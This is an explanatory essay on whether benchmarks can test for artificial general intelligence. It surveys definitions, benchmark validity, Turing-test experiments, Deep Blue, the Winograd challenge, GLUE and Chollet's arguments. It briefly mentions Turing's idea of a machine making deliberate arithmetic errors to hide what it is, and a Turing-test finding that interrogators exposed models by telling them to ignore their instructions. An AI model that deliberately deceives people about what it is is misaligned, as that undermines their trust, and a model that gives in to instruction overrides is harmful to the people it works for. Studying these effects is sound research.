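# Benchmarks as tests for artificial general intelligence, and the objections that developers make them and that they keep changing

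## What it means to use a benchmark as a test for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, who came up with it independently in 2001 as the title for a colleague's book. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people.

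Since Alan Turing proposed a conversational test in 1950, people have repeatedly said that a machine able to pass some particular test would be generally intelligent. Machines have passed many of these tests, and people have complained that the companies building the machines have too much influence over the tests, and that the tests change once a machine passes them. Judging either complaint requires some idea of what a score can show about AGI, which depends on what people mean by the term.

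### Three kinds of definition

Most definitions in use count one of three things: paid work, the abilities of an educated person, or speed of learning.

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 Charter says that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test of this would have to look at jobs, and at whether a system does them better than the people who hold them now. (In 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

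*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", which it measures across ten domains of ability. The paper distinguishes this from what it calls economy-level AI. No single adult has the combined know-how of a workforce, so a system could match an educated adult in all ten domains and still be unable to do most jobs. A system could also do a great deal of paid work but fall short of an educated adult because it remembers nothing of that work the next day.

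Under the learning definition, AGI is a system that learns as efficiently as people do, regardless of how much skill it has accumulated. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, uses this definition in its *ARC-AGI Series*; the idea comes from the researcher François Chollet. On this view, the economic definition is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without making it any better at problems its makers did not foresee.

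A machine can be AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that generative AI systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only where AGI meant beating people at some set of tasks that the claimant was free to choose. It failed on the educated-adult and learning definitions. There was too little evidence about how much labour the systems could replace to reach a verdict on the economic definition. One person did all the scoring, and the systems have changed since. Still, people who agreed on every fact about those systems could have disagreed about whether they were AGI.

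Could more facts settle which definition is right? Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that facts alone could not. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, like health: the word describes and approves at the same time. Anyone who draws its boundary therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. Their taxonomy lists nine places where people who define AGI make such a decision:

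- economic value: whether paid work is what matters most;
- embodiment: whether the system must act in the physical world, as in the test by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, where a machine enters an average American home and makes coffee;
- process or outcome: whether it must think as people do, or only get the same results;
- generality: whether it must be good at everything, which few people are;
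- individualism: whether the comparison is with one person or with a firm, a society or all of humanity;
- instrumentality: whether intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals, or includes judging which goals are worth having;
- measurability: whether to leave out whatever nobody can measure;
- the choice of tasks and benchmarks;
- importing *g*: whether to carry over from human testing the idea of one general factor behind performance on many different tests.

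Some of these decisions are easy to miss. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two researchers did not explain why these abilities should matter less than translation or writing code.

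A natural reply is to treat "AGI" as only a label, used for the sake of common standards. But it seems somebody still has to choose what the standard is for, since a scale that suits tracking progress may not suit judging risk. That choice involves values. Once people have settled on a sufficiently exact definition, though, whether a particular machine meets it is a question of fact, which a test can answer well or badly.

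### The parts of a benchmark

Building the test requires operationalising the definition, that is, replacing an abstract property with a procedure that measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, divides the procedure into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A verdict about AGI also requires a human baseline, a pass mark and a harness. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees.

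An invented example shows how much the result depends on each part of the test. A benchmark consists of 100 requests to an airline's service desk. A group of office workers gets 70 right on average, and the model gets 72. The pass mark is the human average, so the model passes.

The choice of tasks can change the result. Suppose 30 of the requests break the fare rules, so the right response is to change nothing. The model got all 30 right, while the workers, eager to help, got 20. If those requests are removed as too easy, the model has 42 of the remaining 70 right against the workers' 50, and it fails. Real tests have had similar flaws. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

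If the 30 requests are put back and a request counts only when the test-taker gets it right three times in a row, an erratic model might drop to 55 and the workers only to 64. Under the original rule, experienced booking agents tested in place of the workers might score 90, far above the model. For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

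The pass mark matters as much. An airline that wanted to run the desk without staff might require a score of 95, which neither the office workers nor the model would reach. The harness also affects the score. Suppose the model took the test with a searchable copy of the fare rules. Without it, the model might score 58. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

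The two-point margin could also be due to chance, which can easily move a score near 70 by four or five points on a 100-task benchmark. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives an equation in which a score depends on the model's underlying ability, an error term and the test conditions: the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Two scores are comparable only if these conditions match or somebody has worked out how to convert between them.

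### What a score is evidence of

Even a carefully run test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. They look for several kinds of evidence. The tasks should cover the whole property, including the parts that are hard to score. Results should predict something outside the test, such as performance in a real job. Scores should also correlate more strongly with scores on tests of similar properties than with scores on tests of different ones. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, falls short on this last criterion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ follows their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranking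 on other bias benchmarks.

Only about half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that the general lack of it makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. Bean and colleagues' milder judgment of GSM8K is probably a better guide. They find it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but call for more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Inferring "general intelligence" from any list of tasks extends the results much further, to a property whose definition is disputed.

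Even adding up right answers involves an inference. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a plain average treats every question as equally informative about ability. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school tests, instead lets questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones, so two systems with the same number of right answers can receive different ability estimates.

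A benchmark can also become less valid as it is used. One cause is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Test makers usually guard against this by keeping a held-out set of questions from developers. This helps less against a slower process that Bean and colleagues also describe. When many teams work for years to raise their scores on one popular benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit it, even if everyone acts in good faith.

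A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer shows which is better. A saturated benchmark may still be valid, but researchers then move to a harder one, which can look to outsiders like moving the goalposts.

### Criterion and indicator

A test can serve as a criterion, meaning that passing it proves a system is AGI, or as an indicator, meaning that passing it is only evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes a similar distinction about Turing's game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for human. If the game is a criterion, success combined with other things we know about the world entails intelligence. If it offers probabilistic support, which is how the entry interprets Turing's own proposal, success should make an observer more confident that the machine is intelligent, and more so when the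 conversations are long, the interrogators are skilled and the sessions are many.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber describes a tension in treating the Turing test only as a criterion for intelligence. Most philosophers think the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine really passed a full version, refusing to call it intelligent would seem merely stubborn. The tension eases if passing can be very strong evidence of intelligence without being proof.

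People also confuse the claim that an AGI would pass a test with the claim that only an AGI would pass it. An AGI could multiply two eight-digit numbers, but so can a pocket calculator, so that test can rule systems out but can hardly show that one is an AGI. Wozniak's coffee test may have the opposite weakness. Perhaps only a very capable machine could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen, but an AGI without a body would fail. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing thought that doing well in the imitation game was sufficient but not necessary for thinking, since an intelligent machine might play badly.

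A benchmark can serve as a criterion for AGI only if nothing short of AGI could ever pass it, which is a hard condition for a fixed list of tasks to meet. ARC Prize (2025) proposes a criterion that doesn't rely on such a list, under which AGI will have arrived when no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. Failing one puzzle that people find easy shows that this criterion hasn't been met, but no single benchmark can show that it has, because even a perfect score leaves all other tasks untested.

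Some arithmetic shows what this does to the evidence. All the numbers are invented. Before a test, an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of being an AGI. An AGI would pass with a probability of 95%, and 5% of other systems would pass as well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system which passes is an AGI:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68%

Now suppose that developers train their systems with this test in mind, and that 60% of the systems that are not AGI can pass:

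0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635 ≈ 15%

The questions, the pass mark and an AGI's chance of passing are the same as before, but a pass has gone from good evidence of AGI to barely any. Failing is still almost as strong evidence that a system is not an AGI. A system that fails has about a 0.6% chance of being an AGI in the first case and 1.4% in the second. Training towards a test therefore undermines the claim that only an AGI would pass, but not the claim that an AGI would pass.

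In practice nobody knows these figures. The 95% is especially hard to estimate because there is no undisputed AGI to test. A human baseline is a rough substitute.

### The two objections

One objection is that companies with an interest in the result write the tests, pay for them or choose which ones to report. If true, this would give outsiders a reason to suspect that systems short of AGI can pass more easily than they appear to, and that the 5% is really nearer 60%. It would not show that any particular score is wrong. Aguilera Briones compares such a test to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The firm's interest does not make the standard false, but it does make it less fit for public use. The remedy would be checks by people with no stake in the answer. Burnell and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, themselves ask for private test sets and for an independent third party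 to audit both the tasks and the results.

According to the objection about change, the people who interpret the tests name one, decide after a machine passes it that it never measured intelligence, and then name another. Hendrycks and colleagues open with a version of this complaint, describing AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost". Its force depends on how people were using the old test. If they treated it as a criterion for AGI, they must either accept that the machine is AGI or admit that they were wrong about the test. Someone who makes that admission every time is defending a position that no result could overturn. Much less follows if they treated the test only as an indicator, because they can look for better evidence without contradicting themselves when they find that training has made the test easy to pass.

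The two objections also partly conflict. When developers have trained their systems to pass a test, the obvious remedy is a new test, so anyone who raises both objections has to say which changes are legitimate.

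## 1950 to 2020: conversation, chess and language tests that machines passed

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This gives the best-known version, in which a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the person.

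The interrogator may ask about anything that fits in a typed message. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the answer to a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate, and after half a minute gives the sum as 105621, which is 100 too low. The error may be deliberate, since Turing later writes that a machine playing the game would get sums wrong on purpose so that its accuracy would not reveal it.

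Turing based his case for the game on oral exams, which test whether students understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion". He thought that if a machine could defend a line of its own sonnet against follow-up questions, most people would stop denying that it understood, because they have no better evidence that other people think.

Turing claimed less than people often suppose. He did not define thinking or claim to explain consciousness, and he called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

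Some people later treated this forecast as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) cites Goostman as a clearly unintelligent program that had won such a contest.

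Large language models have since done much better. In a public online game run by Jones and Bergen (2023) for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, passed for human 49.7% of the time. Real people did so 66% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. Each judge spoke to a single witness. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to Turing's three-player version, which should be harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

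Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe the experiment in full. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the person. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and supplied background such as recent news. Others also received a persona: an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human in these proportions, where guessing would give 50%:

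| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used its persona, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times in four. Even with the minimal prompt, it met Turing's forecast, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time. But ELIZA came within three percentage points of meeting the forecast among the Prolific participants, so the forecast would have been a very weak pass mark.

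One objection is that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen ran the game again on Prolific with fifteen-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa scored nine points lower than in the five-minute games. The drop could be due to chance, but a conversation of several hours might still expose a machine that passes as human for fifteen minutes.

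The interrogators were also amateurs with nothing at stake. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. The people who thought of these tactics may just have been better interrogators, though. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific participants and were harder to fool. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts and paying people for correct judgments.

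The most important objection for AGI is that the game may hardly measure intelligence. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, partly because some interrogators thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it was given a persona, which taught it no mathematics or chess. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine cannot win by style alone, because it must seem more human than half the real people it is compared with. This reply seems hasty, because linguistic style was the reason interrogators gave most often for their verdicts. If they judge by style, a machine can beat a real person on style.

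Jones and Bergen prefer to read the result as a measure of humanlikeness. In 1950 weakness at intellectual tasks would have given a machine away, but now knowing too much can do so. In their test, a witness's ignorance was among the more reliable signs of a real person. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, which is probably not the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

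### Chess

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in the same year as Turing's paper. According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), Shannon liked chess because it has exact rules and a definite goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He also argued that, because people generally think chess requires thought, a good chess program would either "force us to admit the possibility of mechanized thinking" or make us narrow our idea of thinking.

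Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon expected the first of these. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Allen Newell* dates the three men's chess program, NSS, to 1958. That year they called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger quotes the line from a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase.

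The 1958 statement rested on the assumption that a strong chess program would have to do what strong players do, and pick out the few moves worth thinking about. This was a natural conclusion. A computer could in principle choose a perfect move by working out every possible game, but no machine will ever search them all. Ensmenger's averages for master-level chess are about 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a game, which gives 38⁸⁴ lines of play, or roughly 10¹³³.

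The method that won, called minimax search, was cruder. A program looks ahead a limited number of turns and scores each position it reaches with a formula that estimates who is ahead. It then works backwards, choosing the move with the best score on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the move with the worst score for the program.

Alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that the opponent could answer a second move with a reply that wins a rook. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because they cannot make that move any better.

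Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, identifies this as the main algorithm of Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives Kasparov's rate as two positions a second.

Kasparov won their first match in February 1996 by 4 to 2, but lost the opening game. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called the computer's pawn sacrifice in that game "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, a margin Chabris calls narrow in *Brave New Chess World*.

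In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events thoroughly disproved this. Hofstadter had changed his mind by the 1996 Deep Blue match. He said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," in a New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, as one can fly without flapping wings.

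Deep Blue's search method changed opinion because people had valued chess as a sign of other abilities, and Deep Blue played superbly without them. Davis points out that it could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever stand on a white one. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in *AI as Sport* (Science, 1997) that computer chess resembled a genetics that had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Early chess programs discarded unpromising moves before examining them, and at least one could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a similar position. Programmers dropped both techniques because examining every move won more games. Human players also divide the board into regions and think about each in turn, so they would play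 almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, where a program like Deep Blue could not search far ahead.

Simon told the newspaper that Deep Blue was thinking, because it combined brute force with an ability to recognise and discard useless lines, much as people do, though in different proportions. McCarthy concedes in a footnote to his review that Deep Blue did some of this discarding deep in its search. The philosopher John Searle thought that beating people at chess was no more important than beating them at sums, which pocket calculators already did.

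McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, separates two arguments that others treated as one. He agrees that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejects the argument that blind search cannot be intelligent. He says that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not intelligent, and that a brain's billions of neurons would look just as blind if anyone could watch them work. Grandmasters may compare each position with 10,000 they have studied. People call this insight because the right comparison simply occurs to the player, but they would call it laborious checking if a computer did it.

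In the 1996 article, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be after chess, and proposed the board game go, or filling in a tax return without prompting an audit. Go remained a test for machines until 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a replacement for the Turing test that was meant to be easy to mark and hard to fake. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's organisers, have written its history.

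The best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." A reader takes "it" to mean the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of the world, in this case that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. Other items drew on knowledge about gratitude, or about what a person can see from behind a pillar.

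The rules were meant to prevent shortcuts. They excluded a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant, and another about a race car that zoomed past a bus because "it" was going so fast, since "race car" and "fast" often occur together. Because the test used one version of each pair, chosen at random, a strategy such as "pick the nearer noun" would be right half the time. People score around 95% on the test.

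Several researchers had doubts about the challenge from the start. Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the organisers, in February 2011 that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, thought it was the kind of problem a smart graduate student could solve. Another researcher asked the organisers whether a pass would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent.

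Machines did poorly on the test for some years. The only competition, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems that were easier to write than the original sentences, and the best of the six systems entered got 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and collaborators reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

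Both 2019 systems were language models that had first learned to predict missing words in enormous amounts of text. One common method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate noun and see which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Developers got the models to pass by training them further on similar sentences, including WinoGrande, a large set written by paid online workers. Davis had produced about three good items an hour, so the original collection never reached 300. Kocijan and colleagues say that training a program specifically on Winograd sentences was pointless, because the test was meant for programs that could already interpret pronouns.

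Some of the items were flawed. Other researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of a standard set of 273. In one, a tree falls through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and people say "repair the roof" much more often than "repair the tree". But these flawed items explain only a little of the models' success. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57%, which is about where systems stood before 2019 and far below 90%.

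In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered a fuller explanation, blaming lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and knowledge that the models had absorbed from their training text. When they corrected for these, scores fell significantly. The last of these is harder to judge, since people also learn from experience that trophies go into suitcases. Still, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice. Kocijan and colleagues concede that the early critics were right, and that solving these sentences is no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

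### GLUE and SuperGLUE

By 2018 researchers were moving from single puzzles to collections of tasks. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) averaged a model's results on nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a film review is favourable, or one sentence follows from another. Its makers offered it as a measure of general-purpose language understanding and did not say that a system that passed would be generally intelligent.

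One of GLUE's nine tasks, WNLI, consisted of reworded Winograd sentences. Kocijan and colleagues report that systems built on Google's language model BERT at first did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. By June 2019 a system had reached 89.0%. That same month, the leading models passed GLUE's overall human baseline of 87.1, which came from online workers with only brief training.

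The makers had expected this and had announced a harder collection, SuperGLUE, that spring. It had eight tasks and a human baseline of 89.8, about 18 points above the best system its makers tried. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed this baseline less than two years later, scoring 90.3 in January 2021.

DeBERTa's average score hid some weaknesses. It still trailed people slightly on the Winograd sentences and on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. More serious failures appeared outside the benchmark. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen examined models, including BERT, that had been trained on the GLUE task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to classify the second sentence as following from the first whenever it reused the first sentence's words. For example, they would classify "The actor danced" as following from "The doctor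 near the actor danced." On sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, they did worse than chance.

Microsoft's researchers wrote that DeBERTa was by no means at the human level of language understanding, because people can use what they learned from other tasks to do a new one with few or no examples. SuperGLUE could hardly measure this ability, because it gave models training examples for each task.

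### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that people stop treating an ability as evidence of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency known as the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think* she called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as "just computation".

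Part of the change is only in what gets called AI. Korf notes that computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from specialists) all began as AI and then set up their own conferences, and many of their researchers stopped calling themselves AI researchers. IBM said on its website for the Kasparov matches that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence at all, though it gave some credit to expert systems because Deep Blue had a stored table of opening moves. Korf suspects that IBM saw the matches as marketing and avoided a term that had a bad reputation.

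The rest of the effect has at least two possible explanations. One is a bias against machines, which Turing expected. He wrote that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and that if someone describes how a machine does something clever, they will find the method "rather base". McDermott's argument about neurons shows why no machine could avoid this reaction, since every method looks base when one sees all of it. Feeling seems to play a part too. When Hofstadter stopped treating chess as a mark of deep thought, he still treated music and literature as marks of it, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

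The other explanation is that people learned something about the tasks. Nobody in 1958 knew whether a machine could play championship chess without general intelligence, and the way to find out was to build one. If this explanation is right, the systems that passed should have failed at related tasks that a person with the same score would find easy, and they did. Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, and language models chose the right noun but could not pick the reason it was right. Bias against a winner also cannot explain the doubts that people raised before the machines succeeded. Hofstadter gave his warning about the Winograd sentences eight years before a system reached 90% on them.

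The same events often fit both accounts. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess could be an honest response to a failed prediction, or a convenient shift to abilities that machines did not yet have. The two are hard to separate in the history up to 2020 because the machines that passed were narrow and their critics also knew roughly how they worked. A better trial would need a machine that passed a test and also did well at related tasks. If people still dismissed it once they had learned how it worked, bias would be the more likely explanation.

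## 2007 to 2021: arguments that task scores do not measure general intelligence

Critics who called Deep Blue too narrow had no scale for measuring how narrow it was. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one that they hoped would work for any agent, whether a person, a rat or a chess computer.

### A universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed dozens of existing definitions of intelligence into one phrase, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defined each part mathematically. An environment is anything that an agent can act on. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then takes an action. In one of their examples, an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased,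 an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

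The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on average under this weighting.

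Suppose, for illustration, that there were only three environments: a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe, a maze that takes 5, and chess, which takes 20. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about 1/1,000,000. A computer that wins every game of chess but earns nothing elsewhere would score about 0.000001, while a crude learner that earns half the available reward in the two simple games and nothing at chess would score about 0.078. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

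Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general method for determining which of them run forever.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test, and compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though in practice they can check only for some. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence by a benchmark has the same weakness. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where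 they described the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the value but never finish.

The weights cause problems too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Running a hospital is presumably among those that barely affect the score. The length of a program, and so the weight of an environment, also depends on the programming language. In a language contrived to describe chess in one bit, Deep Blue would appear highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for capable agents, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic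 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as its basis.

Even without these problems, Υ would be an odd measure of AGI if AGI means having abilities as broad as a human's. Legg and Hutter admit they do not know how people would score, and suspect people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

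### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring a system's performance without accounting for the built-in knowledge and training data behind it. A developer can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it better at anything else, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it could handle only slight variations on the situations it had stored.

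OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2, came close to this. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players in a version of the game with 16 characters, while the full game had more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

Chollet uses the same reasoning to explain the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. On this account, people who stopped being impressed by chess machines were correcting a mistake. They had taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, which was easy to do when only humans played well.

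He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. That rules out skill as a criterion of intelligence, but skill can still be an indicator. If a system does thousands of unrelated tasks well, including many that its makers never thought about, then knowledge or training data supplied for those tasks becomes a less convincing explanation of its skill.

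Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People can find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points but do badly when asked for the longest route, even though the two problems look similar. He argues that human intelligence is broad in the way an athlete's fitness is, covering far more tasks than evolution prepared people for but only a small fraction of possible tasks. A measure of intelligence therefore has to specify the range of tasks it covers, which for human-like AI should be tasks that people can learn.

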